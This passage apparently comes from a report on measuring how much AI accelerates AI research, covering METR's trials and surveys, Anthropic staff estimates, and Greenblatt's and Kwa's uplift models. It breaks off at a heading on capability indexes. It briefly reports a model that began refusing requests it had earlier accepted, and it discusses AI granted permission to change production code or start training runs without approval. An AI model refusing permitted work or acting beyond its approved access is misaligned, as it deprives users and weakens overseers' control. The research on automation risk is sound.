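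A trial that stops after one task can also miss drawbacks that appear later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a small game for a website. They assigned tools at random, as in METR's trials, but gave every student some AI. One group had an agent that edited the code directly, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their programs without the agent, most of the first group's advantage disappeared.

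Effects also differ between tasks in the same job. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), an AI design tool saved 27% and 32% of the time on two tasks and had no clear effect on a third. Results are even harder to compare when researchers choose different outcomes. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, but a count of finished tasks can rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures related to productivity, with a typical study using five. Because the tasks and outcomes vary so much, an average over all these trials would have no clear meaning.

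### A biology trial that diverged from benchmarks

Another trial, like METR's first, had a less impressive result than benchmarks had suggested. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could help beginners do the practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on laboratory tasks of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

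Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. AI seemed to help with some steps. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

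Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both rates were clearly too high, but they imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the range of the pooled estimate. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence that knowledge benchmarks are a poor guide to what beginners achieve in a laboratory than that AI did not help them.

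Several things could explain the divergence. Beginners may not notice when an AI is wrong or know what to ask next, and much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some participants also used AI poorly, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, but heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it, who had no experience to correct their view, became more convinced it would have helped.

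The size of the effect does not apply to AI researchers, because they are experts who work mostly on computers. The trial is relevant as a second case, from a very different field, in which a model's high benchmark score did not produce a correspondingly large gain for its users.

### Threats to validity

Researchers often call such trials human uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running these studies, and identified nine recurring difficulties, which they sorted by the kind of validity at risk. Construct validity is whether the trial measures what it is supposed to measure. Internal validity is whether AI caused the difference seen in the trial, and external validity is whether the result holds for other people, places and times.

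The comparison group is a problem for construct validity because people "without AI" still have search engines and code completion, which increasingly contain AI. An uplift of 1.2 over a developer with a plain text editor is a different result from the same uplift over a developer with last year's AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers always name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison, because "uplift" alone is ambiguous.

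The AI can also change during a trial, which has no close parallel in drug trials. Companies update models without notice, and one of the experts described a model that began refusing requests it had previously accepted. The comparison remains fair if every participant gets the update at the same time, but the result then covers more than one version of the model. In the biology trial, participants gained access to two new models partway through.

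A trial has less internal validity when the comparison group secretly uses AI or picks up methods from people who have it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites on the computers they provided, and only four people in the internet group later admitted to occasional use. Such controls are hard to maintain for months in an ordinary workplace. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. Some of METR's developers said being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI, although METR found no clear sign that this explained the slowdown.

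How well a trial's results generalise depends partly on the participants' skill in using AI, which differs between people and grows with practice. One of the experts said a complete beginner might gain little from AI today but succeed with the same model after six months of learning. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate how much a model will help people who have learned to use it. The developers in METR's trial showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is only one or two weeks of full-time work.

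### From a trial to an AI company

Randomisation makes the comparison within a trial trustworthy as long as participants keep to their assigned conditions and finish their tasks. But the results may not apply to the staff of a leading AI company. They have earlier access to stronger models and more practice using them, which suggests a larger speed-up than in the trials. But many of them also know their code as well as METR's open-source developers knew theirs, and AI helped least with familiar work. No trial described here took place inside such a company, so the net effect of these differences is unknown.

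Trials are also slow compared with AI development. METR published the first results of its follow-up six months after starting it, and Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after their last session. A co-author of the biology trial, writing for METR, says that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and that four new leading models appeared during the trial. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide. For an early warning, the trials would help calibrate faster measures, since trial results usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

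AI also changes which tasks people choose. Some of METR's developers said they now took on different work that suited their agents' strengths. A trial with tasks fixed in advance leaves this out, so it underestimates the benefit of AI if the new work is valuable and nobody would have attempted it without AI.

AI companies could run a more relevant experiment. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce new technology in stages. A company could randomly choose which research teams get a new model first, then compare what the teams achieve over several months, including any work they would not otherwise have started. However, the comparison would probably understate the model's effect, because teams in the same company share code and tools, so those still waiting for the model would benefit from what others had built with it.

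## What researchers and engineers report about themselves

AI companies often ask their own staff how much AI helps them. A survey is cheap and quick, and it can cover models that nobody outside the company has used. But respondents have to imagine how their recent work would have gone without AI, and METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced developers can misjudge this badly.

### METR's survey of technical workers

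METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It used a convenience sample, made up of people it could easily reach, mostly through GitHub, X, academic directories and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

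To measure value uplift, the survey had respondents estimate how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers implied a value uplift between 1.4 and 2, while the median speed uplift was 3.

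METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 as a forecast for March 2027, so respondents expected the uplift to grow more slowly than it had over the past year. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and it is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed at the time. AI was slowing those developers down, so the 2025 figure may be too high.

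The answers were broadly consistent with each other. METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers, and the value measures were moderately correlated. But the questions about months and about the fraction of value should have given about the same uplift, and they differed noticeably. Respondents seem to have had a rough sense of AI's benefit that they could not turn into a precise number. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the developers in the 2025 trial gave similar estimates before and after their work and were wrong both times.

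Another check was how much salary people would give up to keep using AI. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary for a month of access, which seems consistent with a large benefit. METR considers this weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire salary. Employees' answers are also a poor measure of AI's value at work, since most of that value goes to their employers.

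METR's staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks that AI does well. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff were more accurate, which would mean that the other groups' answers were too high.

METR also reviewed the seven people who had answered 10 or more on at least two value questions. It could look at public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their accounts did not fit its sense of what agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little information to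 judge. Seven extreme answers among 349 hardly affect the median, but they can raise the average considerably, and the effect is larger in a smaller survey.

### Why speed uplift is higher than value uplift

AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on work they would otherwise skip. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Suppose she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on the website and 36 hours on research that AI does not speed up. Without AI the website would take 120 hours, so the same week's work would take 156 hours. Her speed uplift is 156/40, or 3.9.

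But without AI she would not have built the website and would have spent those 4 hours on research as well. If the website is worth as much to her as 6 hours of research, AI has raised the value of her week from 40 hours of research to 42, a value uplift of 1.05. Both figures are correct. The first applies to the tasks she chose because she had AI, many of which were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

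AI can also increase the value of work more than its speed. If it makes a very valuable project possible, comparing task times may miss most of the benefit. On the whole, METR's respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value, as METR had predicted, but the gap was smaller than it had expected.

Similarly, Anthropic staff estimated in an August 2025 survey that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise (*Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*). Agents also create some new work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the agents. An employee who builds such a tool in an hour instead of a week could report an enormous speed-up on a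 task that nobody needed before there were agents.

### Anthropic's figures from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published staff estimates for several of its models, mostly in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. The table shows percentage gains as multiples, so a 50% gain appears as 1.5.

| Survey or report | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity gain from using Claude | 1.5 |
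| Opus 4.5 system card, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Uplift from the model | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| Opus 4.6 system card, February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity uplift from the model | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | 130 people, polled on Slack | Productivity uplift compared with no AI at all | Geometric mean about 4 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Anthropic staff, informally | Uplift from internal models | About 12 |

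The 2025 survey repeated an earlier one. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) reports that staff had seen a gain of only 20% a year before, when they used Claude in 28% of their work instead of 60%. The later figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 (2025), Opus 4.6 (2026) and Mythos Preview. Cotra describes the twelvefold figure as informal.

The rise from 1.5 to 12 probably reflects a real increase, because the models improved greatly and staff used them for more of their work. The size of the increase is much less certain. The respondents changed from a broad group of staff to a few heavy users and back, and Anthropic reported medians for some models and averages for others. In the Opus 4.6 survey, that choice alone changes the result from 2 to 2.5. People who have worked with AI for two years may also find it harder to remember working without it.

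The most recent survey of Anthropic's staff is much larger but asked a narrower question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 59% of staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults. The question was about tasks that AI is well suited to, so the uplift over a whole job could be much smaller.

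People at Anthropic gave very different estimates of how much AI was speeding up the work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In the company's staff survey that month, the median answer was that AI had doubled productivity. The estimates may differ partly because Amodei was describing the company's overall progress while the staff were describing their own tasks.

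In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees credited the model with independently making several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

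### Redwood Research's objection to the fourfold figure

In April 2026 Greenblatt objected at Redwood Research that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by a fourfold gain. He listed several quantities that staff might have in mind when they report an uplift of 4:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** everyone at the company does everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings, but without AI.
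- **Parallel labour acceleration:** the company has four times as many people of similar skill, also without AI.
- **Current work acceleration:** last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Greenblatt considers parallel acceleration much less useful than serial. Current work acceleration has the same flaw as speed uplift.

His calculation uses the serial meaning and the Cobb-Douglas model with his exponent of 0.55, so four times the labour makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or 2.14, times faster. He attributes two-thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which researchers' speed does not affect. The overall pace is then

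(2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

This is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this was happening. If he came to believe it was, he would cut his median forecast for when coding will be fully automated from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

The result depends heavily on the assumed exponent and the assumed share of progress due to algorithms. Greenblatt calls exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and estimates of the share also vary. The table applies his formula to different values.

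| Labour exponent | Share of progress from algorithms | Pace with four times the labour | Labour uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Two-thirds | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | Two-thirds | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.7 | Two-thirds | 2.09 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | Half | 1.57 | 7.4 |

With an exponent of 0.3, a true fourfold uplift would make progress only a third faster, which would be hard to notice over a few months. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40, about ten times what its staff reported. In Greenblatt's formula, that implies an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt leaves out diminishing returns, while Anthropic expects each further advance to take more effort, which may explain part of the difference. He asked the company to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

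The record did not clearly show that progress had been too slow for a fourfold gain, so the objection was weaker than it could have been. Anthropic's capability index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times faster in the period before Mythos Preview than in the earlier period, depending on where the company divided the two. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the change to human research. It also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have sped up work done before it existed. Greenblatt replied that if weaker models had already caused some acceleration, a stronger one should cause more.

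The pace of progress in April therefore could not confirm or refute the fourfold figure. Greenblatt guessed that the true labour uplift was 1.55, based on his own use of AI and conversations with Anthropic employees. He thought well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. In his formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes progress about 18% faster. This is near the middle of Amodei's range, although Amodei was speaking before Mythos Preview.

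The calculation's weakest premise is its assumption about what the staff meant by productivity. If they were thinking of how long their current tasks would take without AI, they could have reported a fourfold gain even though useful labour rose far less, and the calculation does not apply. Greenblatt complained that there was almost no public information about what the staff were asked or how carefully they had answered. Anthropic published more details in its next system card.

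For the figure of 12, the formula implies progress almost three times as fast, near the top of the 1.1 to 2.9 range that METR estimated for Anthropic in November. Cotra notes that the figure fits well with the labour uplift of about 10 that she infers from a doubled pace. But the two are not fully independent, because METR's team had staff surveys and about 15 interviews to help it judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't tell how much weight these had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

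### A survey used to rule out a risk

Surveys seem to overstate how much AI helps people. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey with the opposite problem. The company wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, but the model passed most of the company's automated tests, so they were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

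METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the design of Anthropic's survey. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at zero and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR also doubted that people who had not used a model for long could judge how much better it might perform with improved software.

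The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and placed the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people still chose a higher answer. Anthropic then asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the eleven whose answer implied low risk.

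After these conversations, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that as a no. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one unknown. METR, which received only summaries of the conversations, saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

In its May 2026 summary, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research during months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report.

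In April, Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos Preview. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time but suspected that the numbers would fall if it did, and it may have been right, since some people had misunderstood the question in February. But following up with only the most worried respondents can hardly raise the estimate, so it risks making the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error for an early warning.

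Survey answers also depend on the time frame. Anthropic later published an extended version of the Mythos survey, and Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* points out an extreme gap between what staff thought the model could already do and what they considered likely within three months. They rated its chances of handling ambiguous week-long tasks by then at almost even. Publishing only the answers about the present would have left out the part most useful for a warning.

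### Correcting today's answers for the 2025 error

A reader might try to correct self-reports using the error METR measured in 2025, a gap of about 40 percentage points between the change in task time that developers believed had occurred and the actual change. One way is to subtract 40 points from the share of time that someone claims to save. Another is to divide a claimed speed-up by 1.49, because the developers' tasks took about 1.49 times as long as they believed.

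| Reported speed uplift | After subtracting 40 points | After dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Both methods fit the 2025 trial, but they give very different results when people report large speed-ups. With subtraction, even someone who reported that AI did everything instantly would get an uplift of only 2.5, so a forecaster using this method could never detect a larger one. The trial gives no basis for choosing between the methods, because no group in it had a large speed-up.

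The error may also have changed since the 2025 trial, which is the only study METR knows of that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. People now use much stronger agents and have had longer to learn what the agents are good for. Some know about the trial and may already have lowered their answers, so adjusting those answers again could correct for the same error twice. The trial also measured time on tasks chosen in advance, and an error in judging time may not apply to estimates of value.

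If self-reports were always off by the same ratio, the trend would still be reliable, because a reported rise from 2 to 4 would be a doubling whatever the true starting point. This requires asking similar respondents the same question each time, which Anthropic's series does not do. The 2025 gap is a good reason to think self-reports are more likely too high than too low, but it can't be used to calculate the true figure.

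### Better designs

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and define it carefully, use larger samples, and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work. Managers see what a whole team delivers and often decide whether AI tools are worth their cost. For questions about risk, METR recommends neutral wording and either including an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting respondents choose any percentage.

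Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about forecasting and understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than from a representative sample. He would also like companies to publish the views of named leaders, and outside organisations to run the same survey at several companies. Well-informed employees may misunderstand the question less often, but they may also have the same views about AI. Surveying a representative sample as well would show how much the choice of respondents affects the results.

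Records of people's work can reduce how much researchers rely on their memory. METR (2026) tested this with 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher considered them a soft upper bound and thought the true uplift was substantially lower. The transcripts record how people spent their time, but the time without AI is an estimate, and the method counts tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

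METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare their forecasts with what they report a year later. Its most ambitious proposal is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take AI away from some of them. Participants would have a reason to answer carefully because they might have to go without it.

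## Adoption, code output and spending

Companies can observe whether people choose to use AI, and they keep records of the code their staff produce and the money they spend. None of this requires anyone to imagine working without AI. But press reports often run together four different quantities:

- adoption, the share of people who use AI tools
- code share, the proportion of new code that AI writes
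- code output, the amount of code each person merges, or adds to the shared codebase
- the division of research budgets and compute between staff, training runs, experiments and AI agents

Adoption, the share of code written by AI, and total code output can each change without the others. If every programmer uses AI only to complete an occasional line, adoption is 100% but AI's share of the code is tiny. If AI writes all of a team's code and the team merges no more code than before, AI's share is 100% but output has not increased.

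### How many people use AI

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so regular visitors are more likely to answer. In 2026 Stack Overflow also changed the question from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work", so part of any change between the 2025 and 2026 results may come from the new wording.

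The definition of a user can affect measured adoption more than the sample does. Among students in the survey behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), adoption was 38% counting only daily users of AI agents, 71% counting everyone who used agents at least occasionally, and 91% counting everyone who used any AI. Adoption can also rise because tools become more affordable. The share of users who saw cost as a barrier to using agents fell from 53% to 38% in a year.

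### What share of code AI writes

Web developers estimated that AI wrote 28% of their code in 2025 and 56% in 2026, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026). beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reports a 2026 sample of 7,258 developers and warns that a survey about AI probably attracts people who already use it.

Companies report higher shares from their own records. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* adds that engineers approve this code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that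 figure includes scripts and experimental code.

The share was far lower across GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's software. METR (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) there. This figure covers one tool and counts commits instead of lines, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures from Google or Anthropic.

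### How much code people merge

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

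The true AI share of code is probably well above 80%. If engineers now merge eight times as much code as before and AI wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge. People who have handed most of their coding to AI are unlikely to write more by hand than before. Anthropic says the remainder includes work by Claude that its records miss, as well as automatically generated files.

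Some of the extra code is for work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes may have been valuable, but Anthropic would hardly have had someone spend four years on them, so counting four years of saved labour would exaggerate the gain.

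### Kwa's estimate from the eightfold figure

In July 2026 Kwa asked what the eightfold rise implies about researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having all researchers do everything twice as fast. He began with four assumptions:

- Each line of code is as useful as a line written before 2025.
- Researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI.
- AI speeds up coding and nothing else.
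- Researchers divide their time between coding and other work in whatever way produces the most research.

The simplest version is a Cobb-Douglas model with code and other work as the two inputs. Code output has grown by a factor *M*, and other work has stayed the same. If *f* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, the uplift *U* is

*U* = *M*^*f* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This version assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, σ = 1. For other values, Kwa uses the general formula that includes Amdahl's law as a special case:

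*U* = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here *s* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Anthropic did not report *s*, only total output, which also depends on how long people spend coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster and researchers spend half as long on it, they produce five times as much code. Kwa works out how researchers would best divide their time at each value of σ, and obtains

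*M* = *s*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1)

With *M* at 8 and *f* at 0.5, the two equations determine *s* and *U* for any σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Implied gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work (low σ), researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for output to grow eightfold. As σ rises, they spend more time coding and the required speedup shrinks. These two effects nearly cancel, so the uplift hardly depends on σ. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when output has grown by a factor of about 7.4.

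Kwa also tried a model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. If low-stakes code used to take half of all coding time, AI now speeds it up 22.6 times and high-stakes code only 2.8 times, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66 across the mixtures he finds plausible, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

### Objections to the estimate

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, which is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. In the simplest model, the uplift would be 2 if coding took a third of their time, and 1.87 if it took 30%. Whether the uplift exceeds 2 therefore depends on a share that nobody has measured, and Kwa agrees that a fuller analysis should vary it. He also assumes that AI speeds up no other work, which lowers the estimate. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

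AI may also use more lines of code for the same task. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and added about 1.83 times as many lines per completed set of changes when they could use it, with a wide interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold figure by 1.83 gives 4.4, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of only 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem to write much longer code. But researchers who no longer have time to read their code may not notice it becoming bloated.

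Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. His model allows for some of this, because each extra line adds less value than the one before, but it leaves out people who write code because coding has become fun or who misjudge what is worth building.

Other work could also be a strict bottleneck (σ = 0). Even with instant coding, researchers could then only double their other work, by spending all their time on it, and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would be impossible, so Kwa rejects σ = 0. He also considers values below 0.5 implausible, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and take up less than 17% of researchers' time.

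This argument depends on researchers writing only as much code as their research needs. Someone confident that other work is a strict bottleneck could instead conclude that most of the extra code is wasted. Anthropic has met such bottlenecks. Human code review now delays the rest of the work, and staff produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The eightfold figure also averages over everyone who merged code in the previous twelve months, not only researchers. If most of the increase came from people building products, the uplift in research would be smaller. Kwa thinks changes in who contributes are unlikely to matter much, but Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's 2025 trial, is more worried about them.

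Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number, since "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. For that figure, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

The difference between Kwa and Rush matters less for the pace of AI progress than for the work of individual researchers. If Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is right and algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, an uplift of 2.5 across the whole research staff makes overall progress about 1.4 times faster, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it about 1.2 times faster. An eightfold rise in code can therefore correspond to a fairly modest acceleration, even if Kwa is right.

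### Why adoption is not a measure of acceleration

When people are free to choose their tools, adoption is good evidence that they find AI useful, but they can be wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, adoption, code output and self-reports would all have suggested that AI was speeding up the group, when it was slowing them down. People may also use AI because their employer expects it or because it makes work less tiring.

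To find out whether adopting AI raises output, researchers need to know what similar people would have produced without it. Google reported that agents and engineers completed a complex code migration six times faster than had been possible a year earlier. This is weak evidence that AI caused the speedup, because a company can choose which project to publicise, and the engineers may have learned from earlier migrations.

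In randomised trials, which provide a better comparison, the effects on finished work have been much smaller than an eightfold rise. For example, developers in the three field experiments completed 26% more tasks, and Anthropic's social scientists did not produce more papers, although neither group consisted of AI researchers.

Adoption, code share and code output are therefore most likely to be too high as measures of acceleration. They include work of little value and leave out the thinking, reviewing and waiting for experiments that limit research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code.

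Adoption and code share have the opposite problem as they approach 100%. If AI's share of the code rises from 80% to 96%, it gains only 16 percentage points, but the share left for people shrinks to a fifth of its former size. AI could also take over experiments and planning without changing the code share. A forecaster who watched only these two measures could conclude that automation was slowing when the measures were just nearing their maximum.

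### Staffing, spending and permissions

Much less public information exists about how companies divide their research budgets and compute than about their code output. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from its spending, but not how much of that compute runs agents that work on the company's own research.

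In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for companies and outside organisations to track. Five concern how companies use their people, money and AI systems.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time use | Less time writing code and running experiments, more time directing AI and checking its work | The company, if it installs tracking software | Priorities change for other reasons, and software misses thinking away from the screen |
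| Researcher headcount and performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the most productive and the rest | Personnel departments; outsiders can see some of it on LinkedIn | Funding affects hiring, and individual contributions are hard to measure |
| Division of compute | A larger share for running AI models internally, especially relative to serving customers | Infrastructure and finance teams | More efficient models need less compute for the same work |
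| Capital share of research spending | A rising share for compute | Finance departments | Larger training runs, chip prices and waste also raise it |
| Permissions given to AI | AI may change production code or start training runs without approval | Teams that control access | Staff may grant exceptions or approve actions without really checking them |

Data on how researchers spend their time would help to test Kwa's argument. The share of time that Anthropic's staff now spend coding would indicate which row of his table is most accurate, and old records could replace his guess about the period before AI. The company would still have to examine a sample of the extra code to find out whether it is valuable.

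Headcount is the least reliable early sign of the five. Before full automation, AI can make each researcher more valuable, so a company may hire more people while handing more of their work to AI. Headcount therefore tends to make automation look less advanced than it is.

Capital share tends to err the other way. Its formula is

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

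Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If larger training runs then double its compute bill to $12 billion, the share rises to 86%, even though AI has not taken over anyone's work. A breakdown of compute by use would show the cause, because the extra spending would appear under training rather than internal use of AI. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics for this reason.

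Even a full set of metrics could miss the most important change. If AI took over the last activity that still held progress back, such as setting the overall direction, progress could speed up greatly, but time use and spending would hardly change. Most of the metrics are also lagging indicators.

Companies would collect most of the data, and outsiders would find it hard to check. A company might understate automation to avoid government intervention, while one that sells coding agents benefits from reporting that AI writes a high share of its code. Chan and colleagues suggest independent checks and confidential reports to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

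METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was a partial check of this kind. According to Lorica, METR saw data on training compute and staffing during its 11 weeks of work. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell what kinds of evidence Anthropic withheld.

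## Measures of how fast whole companies are progressing

Code output and spending show how a company does its research. Analysts can also examine the results by testing the company's successive models and calculating how quickly they improve. This comes closest to measuring the acceleration factor, and it doesn't require guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. But analysts need a common scale for models released years apart, and a faster pace on that scale can have many causes.

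### How a capability index works

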